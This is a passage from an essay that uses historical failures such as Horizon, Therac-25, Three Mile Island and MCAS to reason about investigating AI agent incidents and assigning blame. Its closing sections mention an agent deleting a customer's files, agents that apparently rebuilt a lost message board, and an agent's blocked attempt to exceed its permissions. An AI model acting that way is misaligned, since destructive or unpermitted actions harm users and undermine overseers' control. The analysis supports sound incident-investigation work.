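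The same problem recurred among unconnected users in all six cases, so repetition alone does not distinguish a design fault from user error, but it does make a purely individual explanation unlikely. Hundreds of subpostmasters would not all have started stealing when new software arrived, and hundreds of Audi drivers were not all unusually clumsy. Repetition is a reason to look for something the users share, such as a bug or a layout that invites a common mistake.

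Investigators can better distinguish design faults from operator error by comparing similar operators on different designs and by trying to reproduce the failure. Chapanis compared similar crews in different cockpits, and Hager could produce the overdose whenever he wanted. With the Audi, nobody could make an unmodified car behave as the drivers described.

Access to records helped only when the records did not come from the part under suspicion. Horizon's accounts were useless as evidence of theft because the subpostmasters disputed the accounts themselves. During the first overdose in Tyler, the Therac-25 displayed too low a dose because the radiation had overwhelmed its sensors. An AI agent's confession has the same weakness because it comes from the agent under suspicion.

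A company that blames its users may be right, but nobody should rely on its explanation until an outsider has seen the evidence. The explanations that proved wrong came from organisations with something to lose, such as AECL and the Post Office. Audi also had something to lose, but governments checked its explanation and agreed. When hospitals asked AECL for the Therac-25's source code and a printed record of the machine's actions, it refused both requests. Leveson and Turner note that users found the faults anyway, and quote a proposal for independent experts to assess each new type of machine before anyone uses it.

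### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes a tendency to blame a person with limited control over an automated system when the system fails. The term "moral crumple zone" refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Here the person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation at their expense.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators thought there was too much water and turned off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level the operators needed to know, and managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline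 blaming the accident primarily on human error.

Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes but objects to stopping there, because the designers and managers had more control over the conditions in which the operators worked. Leveson and Turner make the related point that the phrase "human error" can describe almost any accident, since people also design the parts that break, so it is little help in preventing the next one.

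The crumple zone concept can be used to predict who will get the blame, but not to establish whether they deserve it. The Audi drivers were also the nearest humans to a complicated machine, and most of them had in fact pressed the wrong pedal. With AI agents, the blame may even shift from people to the machine. Critics who accuse companies of hiding behind "rogue AI" are in effect describing a crumple zone in which the model, rather than the operator, absorbs the blame. In either case, an investigator has to find out who could have prevented the harm and what they knew.

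### From design faults to goals

Chapanis's method would work on AI agents. If an agent deletes a customer's files, researchers could give several other models the same task with the same permissions. If most of them also delete the files, the setup is probably to blame, although models with similar training may share a fault. If only the original model does, blaming the customer is much less convincing.

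But this would only show whether the fault was in the model or in its surroundings, which leaves open whether a faulty model was incompetent or misaligned. The Therac-25 had no tendency to seek overdoses, and Horizon had nothing to gain from a subpostmaster's conviction. These cases are a good reason to distrust a vendor who blames a customer, but they do not make it more likely that an agent was pursuing a goal of its own.

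MCAS followed a fixed rule, although it looks most like an exception because it pushed the Lion Air plane's nose down more than 20 times while the pilots kept pulling it up. If pilots switched off the motor that moved the tail, MCAS had no other way to lower the nose and did not search for one. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, replaced their message board when they lost it.

The Therac-20's blown fuses are a closer parallel to the argument that small failures can warn of large ones. The same bug that was only a nuisance in Chicago killed people in Texas because AECL had removed a safeguard, without the software becoming any more capable. An AI agent's blocked attempt to exceed its permissions may likewise reveal a fault that would be dangerous elsewhere, but it does not show whether the fault is a bug or a goal.
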